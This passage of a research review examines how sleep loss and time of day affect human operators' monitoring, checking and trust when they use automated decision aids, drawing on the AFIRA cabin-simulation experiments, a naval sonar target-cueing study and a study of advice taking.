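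The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. It depends on a three-way comparison between the version of the aid, the time of day and the block, with 16 students using each version. That comparison gave a p-value of 0.05 for the time to identify faults and between 0.05 and 0.10 for oxygen control. The researchers chose to report results in the latter range because a decline in performance could matter in practice.

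Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiments with rested students offer some support, because problems with the return to manual work again appeared only with the most automated aid. Manzey's group also cites an opposite result from a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others. People in that experiment returned to manual work better after using an aid that acted on its own unless they stopped it, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But Manzey's group considers this result hard to interpret, because the aid gave people a fixed time to object and so the groups worked under different time pressure.

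The loss of the aid in block 5 was also a mild test, because students in the second session knew from the first session that they would have to work without AFIRA at the end. An operator whose aid stops without warning at 5 a.m. would have no time to prepare.

The version of the aid had no detectable effect on how thoroughly students checked its diagnoses or on how many followed the wrong one. This may be because both versions required the student to judge whether the diagnosis was right, and differed only in who did the work afterwards.

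Other tasks have produced a different result. According to Manzey's group, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots with two aids, one that identified the type of icing on the aircraft and one that also recommended what to do about it. Both aids led to worse decisions when they were wrong, but the one that made recommendations did more harm. Reichenbach's group could easily have missed a similar effect, because only eight students received AFIRA's wrong diagnosis with each version at each time of day.

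The increase in verification time at night may have come mainly from students who received only a diagnosis. With the aid, the first repair order was almost always correct, so students should have taken about as long to send it as to identify the fault. Verification time across all students rose by three seconds at night, yet students with the more automated version identified faults as quickly at night as by day. The researchers found no difference between the versions in this increase, but with 16 students in each group they could have missed one. If the increase did come mainly from the diagnosis-only group, it would be poor evidence that users of the more automated version became more careful.

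### Why the tired students may have checked more

Reichenbach and her co-authors' main explanation is that the students compensated for their sleepiness by putting extra effort into checking. They also cite studies of risk-taking in which sleep loss made people more cautious.

Their remaining suggestion is that checking helped the students stay awake. AutoCAMS left them plenty of time to become drowsy. If a student took 20 seconds to check a diagnosis and the repair lasted 60 seconds, six faults would fill only about eight of the 40 minutes in a block. For the other 32 minutes, the student would have had little to do except enter carbon dioxide values, click on the icon and watch a system that was running normally. Opening a few more readings after an alarm may have been welcome.

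The researchers conclude from this that the effect might hold only when workload is fairly low. An operator who has to handle several faults at once doesn't need extra activity to stay awake and has less time to check. Experimenters could test this idea by making faults more frequent or adding a demanding secondary task. If tired operators then checked less than rested ones, the result with AFIRA would apply mainly to quiet shifts.

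The pattern of checking could also help distinguish the explanations. Someone who opens readings to stay awake might open irrelevant ones too, or look around the system between alarms, while someone trying to prevent errors should concentrate on the readings that could reveal a wrong diagnosis. The published measures cannot show which the students did, because they include only necessary readings opened between the alarm and the first repair order.

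The warning in the instructions may also have mattered, because it gave every student a reason to treat checking as part of the main task. An operator who has used a reliable aid for months without hearing the warning again might see the same checks as optional.

### The 2009 conference paper

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had reported a similar result two years earlier in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids in states of fatigue*, published in the 2009 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Clegg and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that fatigued operators tended to compensate by sampling more information.

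It is not established whether the two papers describe the same participants. They have the same authors and nearly identical titles. In 2011 the authors also described their results as "first insights" into how sleep loss affects the use of decision aids, which would be odd if they had already published a separate experiment on the question. However, their 2011 article does not cite the 2009 paper, either as an earlier report of the same data or as independent support. Without clear evidence of a second group of participants, it is safer to count the two publications as one experiment.

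## The same kind of aid at 5 a.m. without enforced sleep loss

The Berlin students worked their night session after more than 20 hours awake and near the low point of the body clock, so either the sleep loss or the hour could have made them check more. Clegg and colleagues, most of them at Colorado State University, tested people on the same simulation and aid at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., after letting them sleep freely the night before. The 5 a.m. group looked at the cabin's readings more often than the 5 p.m. group, but was not detectably better at repairing the fault that AFIRA misdiagnosed.

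### The model behind the experiment

The experiment was part of a NASA project on long space missions. Gore's *Using Empirical Research and Human Performance Modeling to Predict Astronaut Performance* describes the worst case that concerned the researchers, in which tired astronauts with too little to do suddenly face an automation failure and must diagnose it at once.

The researchers built a four-stage model of how an operator deals with such a failure and called it CODDMAN, for complacency, detection, diagnosis and fault management. The operator monitors the system, notices that something has gone wrong, works out the cause, and then repairs the fault while keeping the system safe. Clegg's group expected fatigue to harm monitoring and detection more than the later stages, because waiting for something to happen is dull, whereas diagnosing a fault may be absorbing enough to rouse a tired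 person.

They also asked whether the extra checking reported in the 2009 Berlin paper would occur without sleep loss. The Berlin finding suggests that tired operators might monitor a system more actively, which is hard to reconcile with the model's implication that they monitor it badly.

The project turned its models into software for mission planners. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent explain in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* that the software uses an astronaut's sleep history to lengthen the predicted time for each task or lower its predicted accuracy. As they describe it, fatigue can only worsen the simulated operator's performance, so the software has no obvious way to represent someone who responds to tiredness by checking more.

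### Separating the body clock from the night awake

If the Berlin students checked more because they had been awake for 20 hours, people who get up for a 5 a.m. session should check no more than people tested at 5 p.m. If the body clock was the cause, the 5 a.m. group should check more even after a night in bed. The afternoon group had probably been awake longer, since someone who gets up at 8 a.m. has been awake for nine hours by 5 p.m., while someone who gets up at 4 a.m. has been awake for only one hour by 5 a.m.

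Early rising may still have cost the morning group sleep. A student who normally sleeps from midnight to 8 a.m. would lose half a night's sleep by getting up at 4 a.m., unless they went to bed much earlier than usual, which is difficult because the body clock keeps people alert into the evening. Clegg's group reports no measure of sleep or sleepiness, so the students' actual sleep loss is unknown and could range from none to a full night.

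The timetable made the comparison between 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. less clear. Each student did AutoCAMS at one hour and a separate multitasking test at the other, and those who started at 5 a.m. came back at 5 p.m. the same day. Some of the 5 p.m. AutoCAMS group had therefore been in the laboratory at 5 that morning, about half of them if the researchers balanced the order evenly. Any effect of short sleep would then have been present at both hours, reducing the difference between them.

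Grogginess on waking is a less likely complication. Sebok and her co-authors estimate that people perform 35 percent below their rested level when they first wake, then recover half of that loss within 15 minutes and all of it within about 30. The loss is greater in the early hours. But the students had to get to the laboratory and complete two blocks before AFIRA gave its wrong diagnosis, so most of them should have recovered by then.

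### An hour of training and four blocks

The researchers analysed data from 49 people who performed the AutoCAMS task, with a different group tested at each hour. All had trained around midday two or three days earlier. Training was much shorter than in Berlin. It consisted of a 30- to 40-minute slide presentation, then a five-minute practice block with one fault, which AFIRA diagnosed correctly. As in Berlin, the researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and that verifying its diagnoses was important.

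Clegg's group took the procedure from *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), which compared wrong advice with missing advice at an aid's first failure. In the first two blocks, AFIRA named each fault correctly and listed the steps for managing it. For example, it might display "Oxygen valve leak" with the instruction to turn the oxygen flow to high. Ten minutes into the third block, a fault occurred and AFIRA gave the wrong diagnosis and the wrong steps.

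In the fourth block, a fault occurred after one minute and AFIRA gave no help, which the students had not expected. This made returning to manual work harder than in Berlin.

### Looking around between alarms

Clegg's group measured monitoring by how many times a minute each student inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels before a fault occurred. The 5 a.m. group inspected them more often overall. The difference was clearest in the third block, where the group averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (*d* = 0.67). If inspection rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the 5 a.m. group would have inspected the levels more often than one from the 5 p.m. group about 68 percent of the time. With so few students the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for *d*, calculated from the published test result, is roughly 0.1 to 1.2.

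In the third block, the researchers counted inspections made before the fault, when the system seemed to be working normally and AFIRA had given only correct diagnoses. So although they label the block "first failure", the 5 a.m. students' extra inspections were not a reaction to AFIRA's error.

In the fourth block, after AFIRA had failed, the difference was small and could have been due to chance (*d* = 0.29). The failure may have made the afternoon group more watchful. However, the fault in that block came after one minute, which left very little time to measure participants' habits.

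By contrast, sleep-deprived participants in Hockey and Sauer's experiment looked at the cabin values less often. But they also had no decision aid and more secondary tasks, so the two experiments do not show that monitoring increases at the body clock's low point and decreases after long wakefulness.

Clegg and his co-authors say they replicated the trend in the 2009 Berlin paper. The match with the fuller 2011 article is loose, because the Berlin group counted readings students opened after an alarm, while Clegg's group counted inspections before one. The new result still fits the idea that tired people check more to stay awake, since the 5 a.m. students looked around the system between alarms.

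The researchers argue that passive watching is demanding, so tired operators turn it into active inspection. They suggest that it might help to divide the work between operator and automation differently depending on the time of day. But people who worried about missing a fault would also look more often, and the researchers did not ask the students why they did so.

### More steps, but no fewer wrong repairs

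After the alarm sounded, the researchers counted how many of five diagnostic steps each student took before sending a repair order. Averaged over all the faults, the 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. groups did not detectably differ. The 5 a.m. group took more steps when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis than when it gave an earlier correct one, while the 5 p.m. group's average did not change. Clegg and colleagues describe the afternoon students as complacent because they treated wrong advice the same way as correct advice.

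That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a significant change in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. A direct comparison of the two changes, the interaction between hour and type of fault, had a p-value of 0.08. The afternoon analysis included 22 students. If students varied about equally in both groups, that is too few to rule out a real increase nearly as large as the morning group's.

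The repairs are a better guide to whether the extra checking helped. The table gives the averages for both hours together.

| Fault | AFIRA's advice | Correct repairs as a share of all repairs | Time out of range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Third routine fault | Correct | 89% | 84.9 s |
| First failure | Wrong | 17% | 177.4 s |
| Second failure | None | 66% | 130.2 s |

The 17 percent is the average share of each student's attempted repairs that were correct, not the share of students who got the repair right. A student who followed AFIRA and then found the right repair would score 50 percent. For the average to be as low as 17 percent, at least about two-thirds of the students must have scored below 50 percent, meaning they either never found the right repair or made at least two wrong attempts.

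The hour of testing had no detectable effect on this score. In Berlin, more checking was associated with fewer commission errors. In Colorado, the students tested at 5 a.m. looked at the system more and perhaps checked the wrong diagnosis more fully, but they did not send detectably fewer wrong repairs. The researchers write that active monitoring "actually served them well in their diagnosis" at the first failure, but this is true at most of the number of steps the students took.

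One possible reason is the short training. Students may have opened the right readings without knowing what the combination meant, in which case opening more would not have helped. Nearly everyone also did badly, and with scores this low in both groups, any benefit from careful checking would be hard to detect.

The students scored 66 percent on the last fault without the aid, so they could diagnose faults on their own to some extent. But that fault may have been easier, and they met it just after AFIRA had misled them, when they had good reason to think for themselves. No group faced the misdiagnosed fault unaided, so we can't tell how much of the low score on it came from the wrong advice and how much from the difficulty of the fault. The advice probably lowered the score somewhat, since Sebok and her co-authors report that the earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues found a significant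 bias towards following guidance that was wrong but plausible.

The time of day also had no detectable effect on how long oxygen or nitrogen stayed out of range, whereas students in the Berlin study controlled oxygen less well at night. This difference may mean that long wakefulness harms manual control and the body clock alone has little effect. However, the Berlin researchers compared each student with himself or herself, which makes a small effect easier to detect than comparing different people does.

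### The neglected red light

The multitasking test had no decision aid. In three ten-minute trials, 47 students kept a moving target on track, managed fuel tanks, answered radio messages addressed to them and watched a panel of lights and scales. The students who took this test at 5 a.m. did the AutoCAMS cabin task at 5 p.m., and vice versa.

Students performed about as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. on tracking, fuel and messages, and switched between tasks about as often. But those tested at 5 a.m. noticed only 64 percent of the red lights that came on on the panel, compared with 85 percent for those tested at 5 p.m. The drop appeared only when the tracking task was difficult. People in an earlier study had rated watching the panel as boring and generally as their lowest priority.

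As Hockey's model would predict, the 5 a.m. students seem to have put less effort into the least important task. That may also explain why monitoring increased in one test and deteriorated in the other. In AutoCAMS, looking at the cabin was most of the job during quiet periods, whereas the students had to watch for the red light while doing three other tasks. The Berlin researchers had suspected that tired operators check more only when workload is fairly low. The red-light result fits that suspicion, but only indirectly, because the students had no advice to check. It is also one of many comparisons, and there was no such decline for two other events on the same panel, a green light going out and a scale sticking.

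### A weaker strain than expected

Clegg and his co-authors had expected some decline on the complex tasks, though less than on simple ones, and were surprised to find almost none. They concluded that getting people up for 5 a.m. had caused less fatigue than they intended. Their project's meta-analysis had indicated that the early-morning hours do much more harm when people have also lost sleep. They also thought the tasks were interesting enough to keep the students alert.

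Both explanations are plausible, but without a sleepiness rating or a reaction-time test, nobody can check whether the 5 a.m. group was tired. The researchers argue that their sample was large enough to detect effects of practical importance. With about 24 people at each hour, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) but could easily have missed a moderate one.

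The body clock may also affect speed rather than accuracy. Pomplun, Silva and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of circadian phase, time awake, and imposed sleep restriction*, found that body-clock time and hours awake changed how fast people performed a complex visual task but not how accurately. In the AutoCAMS experiment, students at both hours took about 6.7 seconds to make their first diagnostic move after the alarm. This is evidence against a general slowing at 5 a.m., although the alarm was conspicuous and the first move was easy.

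The experiment appeared in the 2015 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society and doesn't seem to have been expanded into a journal article. The project later tested its software against people who ran the cabin simulation alongside a simulated robotic arm. Sebok and colleagues describe that study as a check on how operators divide their time when automation fails, and mention no comparison between tired and rested participants.

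## Target cueing and trust over 24 hours awake

In the Berlin experiment, each student received one wrong diagnosis, after 36 correct ones. Target cueing software, which marks possible targets on an image, makes errors far more often, so researchers can count how many wrong cues the same person accepts when rested and when tired. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues did this in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025). Their 36 participants, all trained military personnel, searched sonar images of the sea floor in four sessions over about 24 hours awake. They accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong cues and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, whether rested or tired, but by the second morning they reported less trust in the system.

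### The search task

The experiment simulated undersea threat detection, a naval job in which operators search sonar images collected by an unmanned vehicle. They look for dangerous objects among sand, rocks, wrecks and fish traps. Dangerous objects are so rare that an operator may find none in an entire set of images.

The researchers inserted ten artificial targets into each set of real sonar images from practice missions. Five were primary targets, the type that participants most needed to find, and the other five belonged to two less important types. Participants drew a box around anything they took for a target, chose its type from a menu and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

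In sessions with the aid, the software drew a dashed circle around objects that might be primary targets. Participants clicked on the circle, pressed "Accept" or "Reject", and then labelled the object as usual. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its cues came with no explanation or confidence rating.

For security reasons, the researchers do not disclose how often the software was right. They report only that its accuracy resembled that of systems in naval use and stayed the same in every session. Without the rates, readers cannot calculate how often participants should ideally have relied on the software, or compare it directly with AFIRA.

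All the participants were on active duty and formally trained for the job. Forty-one took part, but the researchers excluded five because they could not confirm that these people had stayed awake throughout.

### A day and a night of searching

Participants arrived at 6:30 a.m. and did their first session at 7 a.m. They returned to their normal activities wearing a wrist monitor that would detect naps. At 5:30 p.m. they came back and stayed under supervision for sessions at 6 p.m., at about 1 a.m. and at 7 a.m. the next day. The researchers prohibited caffeine, nicotine and alcohol during this period. They allowed up to three hours for each session.

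In the two daytime sessions, half the participants had the aid only at 7 a.m. and the other half only at 6 p.m. Everyone had it in the last two sessions. Smith and colleagues combined the daytime sessions into a single baseline because they expected people to be about equally alert at both times.

Average ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale supported this. They were 4.0 before the first session and 4.1 before the second, then rose to 6.4 at 1 a.m. and 8.1 at 7 a.m. A rating of 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay alert. Participants gave the same rating before and after all but three of the 144 sessions. That is surprising after an hour or more of monotonous searching, and some people may have repeated their earlier answer.

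A mathematical model predicted alertness from the wrist-monitor data on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average predictions for the start of the four sessions were 83, 87, 69 and 58, and scores below 70 indicate a high risk of fatigue-related mistakes. The participants did not take the PVT or another separate test of alertness, so the evidence that they were tired comes from these predictions and their own ratings.

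### Misuse, disuse and other scores

Misuse was the share of wrong cues a participant accepted, out of those they had seen. Accepting a wrong cue was a commission error. Disuse was the share of correct cues the participant rejected.

Together, these scores can distinguish several effects of fatigue. If tired operators accepted the software's cues more readily, misuse would rise and disuse would fall. If they became suspicious of the cues, misuse would fall and disuse would rise. Both would rise if they only became worse at telling targets from rocks.

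The hit rate was the share of the five primary targets that a participant found and labelled correctly. If the software had circled a target, it counted as a hit only if the participant also accepted the cue.

The false-alarm rate was about 80 percent, but the calculation left out harmless objects on the sea floor that participants passed over without marking. For example, if someone passed over 200 rocks, wrongly marked 16 other objects as targets, and correctly labeled four of the less important targets, the researchers would count the four as correct rejections but would not count the 200 rocks. The false-alarm rate would then be 16 out of 20, or 80 percent.

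In sessions with the aid, rejecting a wrong cue also counted as a correct rejection, so false-alarm rates with and without the aid are not fully comparable.

The researchers used the hit and false-alarm rates to calculate detection sensitivity (A′), an estimate of how well someone separates targets from other objects. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would produce 0.5. The participants' averages were low, at about 0.6, but they probably understate the participants' skill because A′ depends on the same unusual false-alarm rate.

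The last score measured how well confidence tracked accuracy. It is the probability that a participant was more confident about a randomly chosen hit than about a randomly chosen false alarm of their own, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence would be no guide to whether an object was really a target. This matters to the navy because operators' confidence ratings help determine what it sends to investigate or destroy an object.

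### The results from session to session

The first column of figures in the table comes from the daytime session without the aid. The last column gives Bayes factors for the three sessions with the aid.

| Measure | Rested, no aid | Rested, with aid | 1 a.m., with aid | 7 a.m., with aid | Bayes factor, aided sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hit rate | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 10.9 for no change |
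| False-alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 38.5 for a change |
| Detection sensitivity (A′) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 9.9 for no change |
| Disuse | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 9.7 for no change |
| Misuse | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% | 1.0, no evidence either way |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 3.3 for a change |
| Task time | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min | 3,271 for a change |

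After a sleepless night, participants found about as many targets as they had by day, made fewer false alarms and finished half an hour sooner. With 36 people and five primary targets each, the hit rates with the aid correspond to about 143, 145 and 141 targets out of 180.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses are that a measure stays the same across sessions and that it changes. The observed disuse rates were about ten times as probable if disuse stayed the same as if it changed. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 91 percent confident that disuse did not change. A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test cannot support "no change" in this way, because it may only mean that the experiment was too small.

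For misuse, the Bayes factor was 1.01, so a person who thought an effect was 50 percent likely before the experiment should still think so. Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue changed neither misuse nor disuse, but their evidence supports this only for disuse. The experiment does not show whether tired operators accept more or fewer wrong cues, although average misuse did fall at night, in the same direction as the Berlin finding on commission errors.

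The disuse result is weaker evidence against a small change than against a medium-sized one. A Bayes factor depends on how large a change the researchers consider plausible, and they used a standard setting for medium-sized effects. Participants also differed greatly in how many correct cues they rejected, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an average shift of about five points.

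The standard deviations the article gives for misuse, only 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, are probably a mistake. If participants had differed so little, a fall of 5.6 points would have been overwhelming evidence of a change. The correct figures may be ten times as large.

### Practice before anyone was tired

Participants gained experience with every session, so tiredness and practice increased together. Comparing the daytime sessions is one way to separate these effects. Half the participants first used the aid at 7 a.m., when the whole task was new to them. The rest first used it at 6 p.m., after searching one set of images without it. The two groups should have been about equally alert.

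| Measure | Aid first used at 7 a.m. | Aid first used at 6 p.m. | Everyone at 1 a.m. | Everyone at 7 a.m. the next day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 30.9% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 87.1% | 77.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Task time | 112 min | 94 min | 84 min | 73 min |

On the first three measures, the 6 p.m. group was already close to the night averages while still alert, so much of the apparent overnight change may reflect the high scores of people doing the task for the first time.

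The times without the aid support the same conclusion. Participants who worked unaided at 7 a.m. took 105 minutes on average, while those who worked unaided at 6 p.m. took 73 (Bayes factor of 10.9 for a difference). Participants who used the aid at the end of the night also took 73 minutes.

These daytime comparisons involve different people, with about 18 in each group, so one group may have been better at the task. In the aided sessions, only the difference in false alarms had a Bayes factor above 3, the researchers' threshold for moderate evidence. But practice is a reasonable explanation for most of the improvement, and Smith and colleagues attribute the steady detection rates mainly to expertise and learning. Wong, Pradhan and colleagues (2020), in *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, likewise saw people improve during a night without sleep.

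The participants may also have hurried to finish, since by the last session they had been awake for a full day and could go home after it. They searched faster without finding fewer targets, so the shorter time alone is not evidence of carelessness. However, the researchers do not report how long participants studied each circled object or whether they zoomed in on it, and the scores do not distinguish a participant who accepted a cue at a glance from one who examined the object for a minute.

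### Confidence in false alarms

Confidence became a somewhat poorer guide to accuracy because participants grew more confident in their mistakes. Their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 at baseline to 2.19 at 1 a.m. and 2.46 at 7 a.m. Their confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6, so even at the end of the night they were usually more confident when they were right.

Smith and colleagues attribute the change to fatigue. They think sleep loss affects judgements about one's own performance more than it affects visual search, because such judgements depend more on the prefrontal cortex. They did not measure brain activity, but they cite earlier studies in which people became more confident as they grew tired.

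The 6 p.m. group's results weaken this explanation, since their confidence tracked accuracy no better than everyone's did at 1 a.m. However, the people working without the aid showed no such gap. They scored 0.73 at 7 a.m. and 0.75 at 6 p.m., so practice with the search does not by itself seem to make confidence less accurate.

Another possibility is that the kind of mistake changed. Beginners may mark many objects that look only slightly like targets and rate their confidence in them as low. As they learn to ignore such objects, only the more convincing false alarms remain, so average confidence in false alarms rises. Participants could then judge each object as well as before and still get a worse score. The fall in false alarms between baseline and 1 a.m. fits this explanation, but the later rise in confidence does not, because the false-alarm rate was the same at 1 a.m. and 7 a.m.

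Researchers could test this by showing people the same difficult objects by day and by night. If people were more confident when tired about the objects they had misjudged when rested, a change in the kind of mistake could not explain the increase in confidence.

### Whether the aid protected performance

Every participant had the aid in both of the last sessions, so the study has no unaided night session for comparison. The steady hit rate therefore cannot show whether the aid helped tired operators keep finding targets. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that a second night was impossible because participants were available only during a limited training period.

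Two other results make protection seem unlikely. When rested, participants found about as many targets without the aid as with it. Smith and colleagues report that trained operators in their earlier experiment, published in 2023, also performed well through a night awake without an aid.

The aid may still have helped at night. Even if alert people don't need it, it could draw a drowsy operator's eye to an object he or she would otherwise scroll past. To test this, experimenters would need to give half the participants the aid at 7 a.m. on the second morning and have the rest search without it.

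### Targets that the software did not circle

Target cueing is well suited to studying omission errors, because the software sometimes leaves a real target unmarked. An operator who depends on the software's circles may search the rest of the image less carefully. Finding one target can also lead people to stop looking for others, an effect called satisfaction of search. Sleep loss could make either problem worse, since following the circles takes less effort than searching the whole image.

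The natural measure is the share of uncircled targets that participants missed, but Smith and colleagues do not report it separately. Their hit rate combines these misses with circled targets that participants rejected and targets they found but labelled as the wrong type.

Two participants can get the same score for opposite reasons. If the software circles four of five targets, one participant might reject a correct cue but find the target that the software missed, while the other accepts all four correct cues and overlooks the uncircled target. Both have a hit rate of 80 percent, but only the second has made an omission error. If sleep loss moved people from the first pattern to the second, the hit rate would not change.

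But disuse would fall, because people would reject fewer correct cues. It did fall slightly, from 21.7 percent at baseline to 19.4 percent at the end of the night, while the hit rate hardly changed. These differences are too small to support any conclusion about omission errors. Separate hit rates for circled and uncircled targets, ideally with an unaided group for comparison, would provide much more direct evidence.

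### What happened to trust

The Berlin and Colorado researchers did not report how much their participants trusted AFIRA. Smith and colleagues measured trust with a 12-item checklist after each session with the aid. Participants rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), how much they agreed with statements describing the system as, for example, dependable or deceptive. Smith and colleagues adapted the wording to target cueing from the original checklist, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

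Participants tended to give similar answers to questions about confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability and trustworthiness, so the researchers averaged these answers into a trust score. Answers about deception, underhandedness, suspicion, wariness and harm formed a second group, which made up a separate distrust score. Familiarity with the system belonged to neither group, so the researchers analysed it alone.

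Average trust was below the middle of the scale at baseline (3.40), and it fell to 3.20 at 1 a.m. and 2.91 at 7 a.m. The evidence for a fall between baseline and 7 a.m. was strong, with a Bayes factor of about 25. The Bayes factor for the change between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. was 3.1, and the evidence for a change between baseline and 1 a.m. was inconclusive.

Distrust did not rise (Bayes factor of 6.3 for no change). Participants apparently came to see the system as less dependable without becoming more suspicious of it. Tired people might also give lower ratings to anything they are asked to praise. Experimenters could check this by having participants rate equipment that had worked perfectly all night.

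The trust score may not have measured quite the same thing each time, because answers about confidence in the system grouped less clearly with the other trust questions at baseline than they did later. Thirty-six people is also a small sample for determining how 12 questions group together. The researchers made no prediction about trust and called this part of their work exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

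### Why people may trust an aid less and use it as before

Participants rejected about as many correct cues at the end of the night as at the beginning, even though their trust fell. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, an article on how to measure trust, reports that people who trust a system less than its abilities warrant tend to reject its help or switch it off, which suggests that rejections should have increased.

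The task may explain this, because each circle surrounds a particular object that a trained operator can judge by its size and sonar shadow. An operator who has decided after three sessions that the software is unreliable will still accept a circle around an object that plainly matches the target and, like a more trusting operator, reject one around a rock. General trust should matter mainly for objects that are hard to identify.

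With AFIRA, an operator who trusts the aid can save several clicks by not opening the readings, so lower trust could directly affect checking. With target cueing, the evidence is already on the screen, and accepting a cue takes the same number of clicks as rejecting it.

Lower trust may also have changed behaviour that the researchers did not report. Operators who trusted the software less might have searched more carefully outside the circles or looked longer at the objects inside them. The half-point fall in trust may also have been too small to affect their decisions much.

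### Fatigue or experience of the aid's errors

Smith and colleagues titled one part of their discussion "Fatigue Negatively Impacts Trust in Automation", but the design cannot show this. Every participant first used the aid at baseline, then again at 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. By the time participants were most tired, they had also seen the most wrong cues.

The researchers note in their introduction that repeated false alarms can reduce trust among people who have slept normally, which they call the "cry wolf" effect. People's use of automation can also change during a long task when they are not sleep-deprived. Wohleber (2019) found in *Vigilance and Automation* that people carrying out simulated surveillance with several unmanned aircraft depended less on the automation as time went on.

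Smith and colleagues cite participants' unchanged familiarity ratings as evidence that fatigue caused the decline in trust. They reason that if repeated use had lowered trust, participants should also have felt more familiar with the system. But they measured familiarity with a single question, and people can know what a system does after one session and still need two more to decide that it makes too many mistakes. The researchers conclude more cautiously that the decline was due to "fatigue and/or use".

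The article does not give separate trust scores for people who first used the aid at 7 a.m. and at 6 p.m., so the comparison that helped with practice cannot be made here. It would reveal little anyway, since neither group had used the aid before.

A control group could use the aid three times on separate days after normal sleep. If their trust also fell by half a point, fatigue would not be needed to explain the drop. Researchers could also test the sleep-deprived participants again after a night of recovery sleep. Their trust should return if tiredness had lowered it, but stay low if they had learned that the system was often wrong.

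### An unpublished trial with a robot

The schedule of a trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston could have helped to separate these explanations. According to *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, trials.co's copy of the registry record (NCT02755493), the trial enrolled 22 healthy people aged 18 to 40 with engineering or programming experience. Participants had to avoid caffeine, alcohol, tobacco and medicines for three weeks beforehand. The trial, led by the physician Elizabeth Klerman, began in April 2016 and finished collecting its main data in May 2017.

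Each participant completed computer-simulated robot missions six times over 72 hours. One test was on the first day, four were during sleep deprivation on the second and third days, and one was on the fourth day. The last test apparently came after the sleep deprivation ended, so it could have shown whether any changes disappeared once people had slept.

TRACLabs, a robotics company, developed the simulation for the project and describes it in *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue*. Operators remotely supervised Robonaut 2, a humanoid NASA robot, on a simulated planetary mission. The company also worked on adaptive automation, which adjusts how much of the work the software does based on the operator's condition. Such a system might carry out more steps when an operator is too tired to keep up.

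The project's stated aim was to study how trust relates to appropriate use of this automation. But the outcomes in the registry are the time participants took, the number of tasks they completed and the resources they used. None of these measures trust or shows whether a participant checked the automation before relying on it. The plan also had only one group, with no comparison to people who repeated the missions after normal sleep.

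The registry lists the trial as completed, but its results do not seem to have been published. Klerman also co-authored a separate study, *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018). Participants who were well rested in their first session made better use of extra cues on the display, perhaps because they had understood the task better. This gives some support to the concern about the Berlin students who first used AFIRA at night.

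## Sleep-deprived people given advice, gambles and changing feedback

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) found that sleep-deprived people gave more weight to another person's advice than rested people did. The experiment involved no automation, but it is the clearest laboratory evidence that tired operators might rely more on a decision aid, because the researchers randomly assigned 96 people to sleep or stay awake and recorded how they used advice. The participants could not check the advice, so the result is hard to apply to an aid like AFIRA. Experiments on gambling and on learning from mistakes are even less direct evidence about reliance.

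### Estimating distances with an adviser's help

The participants were undergraduates. Forty-six of them got up at 8 a.m., came to the laboratory at midnight and stayed awake under supervision, without caffeine, until they began the task at 8 the next morning. The other 50 slept for an average of 6.6 hours and began at 10 a.m., because an earlier start would have cut into their sleep.

On each of 30 trials, participants estimated the flight distance between two European cities, saw an adviser's estimate, and then gave a final estimate. The experimenters described the two advisers as people who had done the task earlier, one ranked 52nd out of 100 for accuracy and the other 7th. The lower-ranked adviser's estimates were off by an average of 55 percent and the higher-ranked adviser's by 16 percent. Participants always knew whose estimate they were seeing.

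The researchers measured how much each participant used the advice with this formula:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km has moved 50 of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight is 50 percent. Keeping the first estimate gives 0 percent and adopting the advice gives 100 percent. The researchers counted any higher weight as 100 percent.

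| Measure | Rested | Awake for 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight given to the adviser ranked 52nd | 22% | 34% |
| Weight given to the adviser ranked 7th | 47% | 53% |
| Average error of first estimates | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| Fall in error after advice from the adviser ranked 52nd | 8.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Fall in error after advice from the adviser ranked 7th | 19.9 points | 26.9 points |

Across both advisers, participants gave the advice an average weight of 43 percent after a night awake and 34 percent after normal sleep. Most of the difference came from the mediocre adviser. With the good adviser, the six-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

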